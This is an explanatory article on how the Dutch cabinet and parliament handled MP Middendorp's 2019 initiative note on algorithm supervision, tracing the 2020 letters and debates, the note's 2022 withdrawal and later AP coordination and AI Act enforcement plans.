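On 6 June 2019, the Justice committee asked the cabinet for its view of Middendorp's note. Sander Dekker, the minister for Legal Protection, replied on 20 April 2020 with two state secretaries, Raymond Knops of the Interior and Mona Keijzer of Economic Affairs. They answered each of Middendorp's requests in the *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming en de Staatssecretarissen van Binnenlandse Zaken* (Tweede Kamer, 2020). They wrote that they largely agreed with his solutions and were often taking the same approach, but for most requests they pointed to work the government was already doing, and they rejected several of his more concrete ideas.

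### The letter of April 2020

Middendorp had asked for a national partnership on algorithms. The cabinet pointed to the Dutch AI Coalition, in which the government works with businesses, civil-society organisations and researchers, and to a platform on AI and human rights that the Interior ministry had started in January. It did not want a single knowledge centre for algorithms. Instead it listed the new platform, an expertise centre for data-driven work, a series of knowledge meetings and a joint study with the association of municipalities. It is not clear that having several places to ask about algorithms would have served municipal officials better than a single centre.

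The cabinet went further than Middendorp on openness in one respect. He wanted organisations to explain their algorithms where possible, while the cabinet told public bodies in its guidelines not to use algorithms too complex to explain reasonably. The cabinet also wanted to put some safeguards into law later. But it thought a public body had to explain an algorithm's rules further only if those rules went beyond a direct translation of legislation.

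The cabinet did not want extra Dutch rules for companies, because the GDPR and consumer law already required them to give people certain information. It thought any further rules should come from the EU, since many companies work across borders. It also rejected compulsory reporting by companies for the time being, because there were no specific standards for them to report against. This removed the first step of Middendorp's supervision scheme for the whole private sector. The cabinet had a point, since an accountant needs a standard to check a report against, but early reports might have helped the government find out which standards it needed.

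The cabinet also rejected the idea behind the coloured passports, that people could state once which algorithms they accept. General consent would not meet the GDPR's requirements, and organisations would still have to inform people each time, so the passport would save them little effort. Consent is also only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Public bodies often rely on their public task instead, so the holder of a red passport could not stop the tax service from running an algorithm on their return by refusing consent. These objections are strong against the passport as a general permit, but weaker against a single setting for refusing cookies, which Middendorp also wanted, because websites generally need consent for tracking cookies.

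On supervision, the cabinet relied on a study by the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners, which the Interior ministry had commissioned in response to three motions, including the one by Middendorp and Drost. In line with the study, the cabinet did not want a separate supervisor for the time being. It thought a new body would overlap and compete with existing ones, above all the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, and it saw no gap in the law large enough to justify one. It did want supervision to become more regular, and it would explore whether the government's internal auditors, the Auditdienst Rijk, could audit ministries' algorithms on a permanent basis.

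The motions had also called for a duty to report algorithms with far-reaching effects. The cabinet instead planned an impact assessment, which an organisation could combine with consulting a supervisor beforehand. This approach is closer to an advance check than to Middendorp's yearly review of results.

He also asked for a taskforce to work out how supervision would operate in practice. The cabinet saw no use for one on subjects it had already studied, but it thought a taskforce might help with questions that were still open and promised a decision around the summer.

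### Middendorp's case for a taskforce

Middendorp argued for his proposals again on 1 July 2020, when the Interior committee debated digitalisation with Knops. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2020), he said the situation had changed completely since he made them. He pointed to the advertiser boycott of Facebook and to people's uncertainty about digital interference in elections and automated decisions at the tax service. Three ministries and the EU were working hard on algorithms, he said, but it was taking a long time. He said the Netherlands should not wait for Europe, and he wanted civil servants to sit down with the online platforms and people who understood the technology to design supervision that the authorities could carry out and enforce.

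His colleagues were not convinced that a taskforce would speed anything up. Verhoeven said some taskforces solve a problem and others buy time. Middendorp replied that his was certainly not meant to buy time, because the government had already lost a lot of time. Özütok had had poor experiences with taskforces and would judge this one by exactly what it was going to do. When Middendorp asked for her alternative, she said it was up to the cabinet to come up with one, because she did not have a building full of experts.

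Verhoeven was more worried that problems were discovered too late. A court had recently stopped SyRI, a system for detecting benefit fraud, and he had just read that the probation service used an algorithm that might discriminate. He wanted public bodies to notify the AP and the Tweede Kamer before they started using a system to make predictions about people. Knops thought the existing arrangements worked, since such cases came to light and led to changes. Verhoeven answered that these changes came after the event, and that people could get into serious trouble in the meantime. The same objection applies to Middendorp's annual reports, although Verhoeven would at least have learned from them which high-risk algorithms existed.

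Knops partly gave way. He compared the problem to that of the fire brigade, which has to put out fires but whose most important work is preventing them. He promised a letter about the taskforce after the summer.

### A project group instead

The cabinet decided against a taskforce on 15 October 2020. It explained why in a second letter in the note's file, which has the same title as the first, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming en de Staatssecretarissen van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2020). Officials had gone through the note, the report of the Temporary Committee on the Digital Future and Middendorp's statements in debates, and concluded that he seemed to want five things:

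- less fragmented policy on rules for algorithms and their supervision
- a more efficient organisation of this work within central government
- faster decisions, to keep up with technical change
- a better ability to look ahead and develop a vision
- more use of public and private knowledge, especially that of technical experts and civil servants.

The cabinet thought existing bodies could achieve all this, so it saw no need for a large new one to bring the parties together. The AI Coalition had grown to about 400 participants, including almost every ministry. Civil servants and ministers already discussed digital policy together under the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy, and the cabinet had plenty of advisers, such as the Rathenau Instituut and the Raad van State. The officials who prepared this conclusion worked within the consultation structure they judged to be good enough, so the outcome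 is not very surprising.

The cabinet did admit that ministries needed a better shared picture of the open questions and had to work on them together more often. It therefore set up a project group of civil servants to draw up a public agenda for policy and research. The group would examine whether algorithms needed more rules and whether the existing rules were workable. It would also consider how to develop supervision further, who checks the supervisors and how to measure an algorithm's quality.

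This responded directly to Middendorp's proposal and addressed much of his complaint about fragmentation. But he had wanted technical experts in the group itself, whereas the civil servants would only consult them, for example at round tables or by commissioning research. The cabinet also offered an agenda of questions rather than the working plan for supervision he had asked for.

### The debate of December 2020

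Middendorp was nevertheless pleased. In a debate with Dekker and Knops on 10 December 2020, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2021), he called the project group a taskforce. He asked how businesses and non-profit organisations would have a say in its work, and whether it would produce results in time for the negotiations on the next cabinet. Dekker said the government was asking outside organisations for their views and would try to send a first report before the March election.

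Verhoeven had interrupted Middendorp's speech to ask whether the Tweede Kamer had ever debated the note itself. Middendorp admitted that it had not in the "formal, old-fashioned" sense, although the note had come up in many other debates. The note was on the agenda of the Justice committee, of which he was not a member. Verhoeven urged him to push for that debate so that members could table motions about the proposals. Middendorp supported the idea but cared more about results than procedure. Verhoeven had the better argument, because without that debate members had no occasion to vote on the proposals the cabinet had refused, such as reporting by companies.

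Much of the meeting was about whether the Netherlands needed an "algorithm watchdog". Dekker still saw no added value in one. In his view, existing authorities already supervised the areas in which algorithms were used, with the AP covering personal data and the AFM, the financial markets authority, covering financial data. He wondered whether a new body responsible for every algorithm would leave the AP with only the processing done on paper. Van der Molen feared that dividing responsibility among authorities would leave nobody responsible for the whole. Verhoeven recalled that the Temporary Committee had put the question of who supervised algorithms to six supervisors at a hearing, and four had each answered that they did. Dekker did not rule out a watchdog later and hoped for more clarity within one or two years.

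Van der Molen also wanted to know which parts of the government used algorithms, and how. Dekker said nobody had collected that information. He did not believe in making an enormous list, because almost every public body that takes decisions uses some kind of algorithm. He preferred principles that applied whenever a public body used an algorithm, such as being able to explain the decision.

Middendorp took a middle position. He said that having no watchdog did not mean having no framework for supervision, and that such a framework was the purpose of his note. He no longer pressed for the public supervisor specialising in algorithms that the note had also proposed. Verhoeven called his approach "algorithm supervision light". Dekker agreed with Middendorp that rules should concentrate on the greatest risks, and thought some principles could apply to both companies and public bodies.

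### Withdrawal in 2022

In 2021 the cabinet sent the Tweede Kamer the project group's results, together with a policy agenda on rules and supervision that was based on them. In a footnote about the group, the cabinet cited the October letter in the file on Middendorp's note. This reference is the clearest documented link between his proposal and later policy.

Queeny Rajkowski, a VVD member, wrote to the Speaker in April 2022, a year after Middendorp had left. In *Brief van het lid Rajkowski houdende overname en intrekking van de initiatiefnota* (Rajkowski, 2022), she announced in a single sentence that she was taking over his initiative note and withdrawing it.

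She gave no reason. The cabinet had already answered the note and its writer was no longer there to defend it, so she may just have been clearing up unfinished business. Her letter directly follows the October 2020 letter in the note's file, which suggests that the debate Verhoeven wanted never took place.

### How the Netherlands supervises algorithms now

By then the government had changed its mind about a watchdog. The coalition agreement of December 2021 provided for an algorithm supervisor, and the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations referred to that agreement in a 2022 letter on the subject. In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet also cited a motion by Stephan van Baarle of DENK and others. Van Baarle and his co-sponsors wanted algorithms checked for transparency, discrimination and arbitrariness, and a stronger watchdog role for the existing supervisors. None of the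 documents found so far links the government's decision to Middendorp's note.

The cabinet gave the job to the AP, which has coordinated the supervision of algorithms since 2023. The cabinet told the Tweede Kamer that the AP would identify risks, strengthen cooperation between supervisors and work towards a shared explanation of the rules. The budget for this work started at €1 million in 2023. The AP's role is quite close to one part of Middendorp's plan, a small organisation that would share knowledge and cover the areas where other regulators' work overlapped. However, he wanted a new supervisor that would make organisations publish yearly reports and could step in itself. The AP can act against the misuse of personal data, but its coordinating role does not include a general system in which accountants check annual reports on algorithms.

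The government also has a public register of algorithms, the kind of list that Dekker did not believe in. Ministries are supposed to enter their algorithms in it, although Six Dijkstra complained in 2025 that many were slow to plan for this. The register serves Middendorp's aim of telling the public more, but it owes at least as much to Verhoeven and Van der Molen, who demanded to know where the government used algorithms. It covers only government algorithms, while Middendorp wanted companies to report as well. He also wanted organisations to publish the results their algorithms produced, in addition to describing how they work.

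For companies, the main rules now come from the EU, as the cabinet wanted in 2020. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Decentralised supervision and coordinated enforcement*. The Act is stricter for riskier AI systems, which fits Middendorp's approach. The Council of the EU lists requirements for high-risk systems on data, documentation, transparency, human oversight and robustness. As of late 2025, most rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027.

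The act leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, which Middendorp's definition included. Unlike his plan, it requires providers to check that a high-risk system meets the requirements before they sell it, and they must keep monitoring it afterwards. Middendorp had opposed advance approval because it would take too many inspectors, but for many of these systems the provider does the check itself.

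Article 86 closely resembles his idea of meaningful transparency, giving people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system. The cabinet explained to the Tweede Kamer in 2026 that organisations also have to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.

That explanation was part of the cabinet's plan for supervising compliance with the AI Act. On 20 April 2026, the cabinet sent the plan to parliament with the Staten-Generaal's *Beslisnota bij Kamerbrief Inrichting toezicht op de naleving van de AI-verordening* (2026) and published a draft implementing act. The law firm De Clercq describes a "hybrid" model in which ten existing authorities supervise AI in their own fields, such as finance or product safety. The AP and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur will coordinate their work, and the European Commission will supervise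 general-purpose AI models. According to Conventus Law, the draft contains no national requirements beyond those in the AI Act. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur*, the cabinet added that it expected changes to the AI Act during 2026 that would make compliance easier, and would include them in the bill where possible.

Middendorp had also wanted existing regulators to keep their powers, with someone to handle overlaps between them. The draft shows how hard it is to divide those powers. The financial markets authority (AFM) was positive about much of the draft, but in June it objected to the division of powers between itself and De Nederlandsche Bank, the central bank, because it thought this would hinder effective supervision (AFM, 2026).
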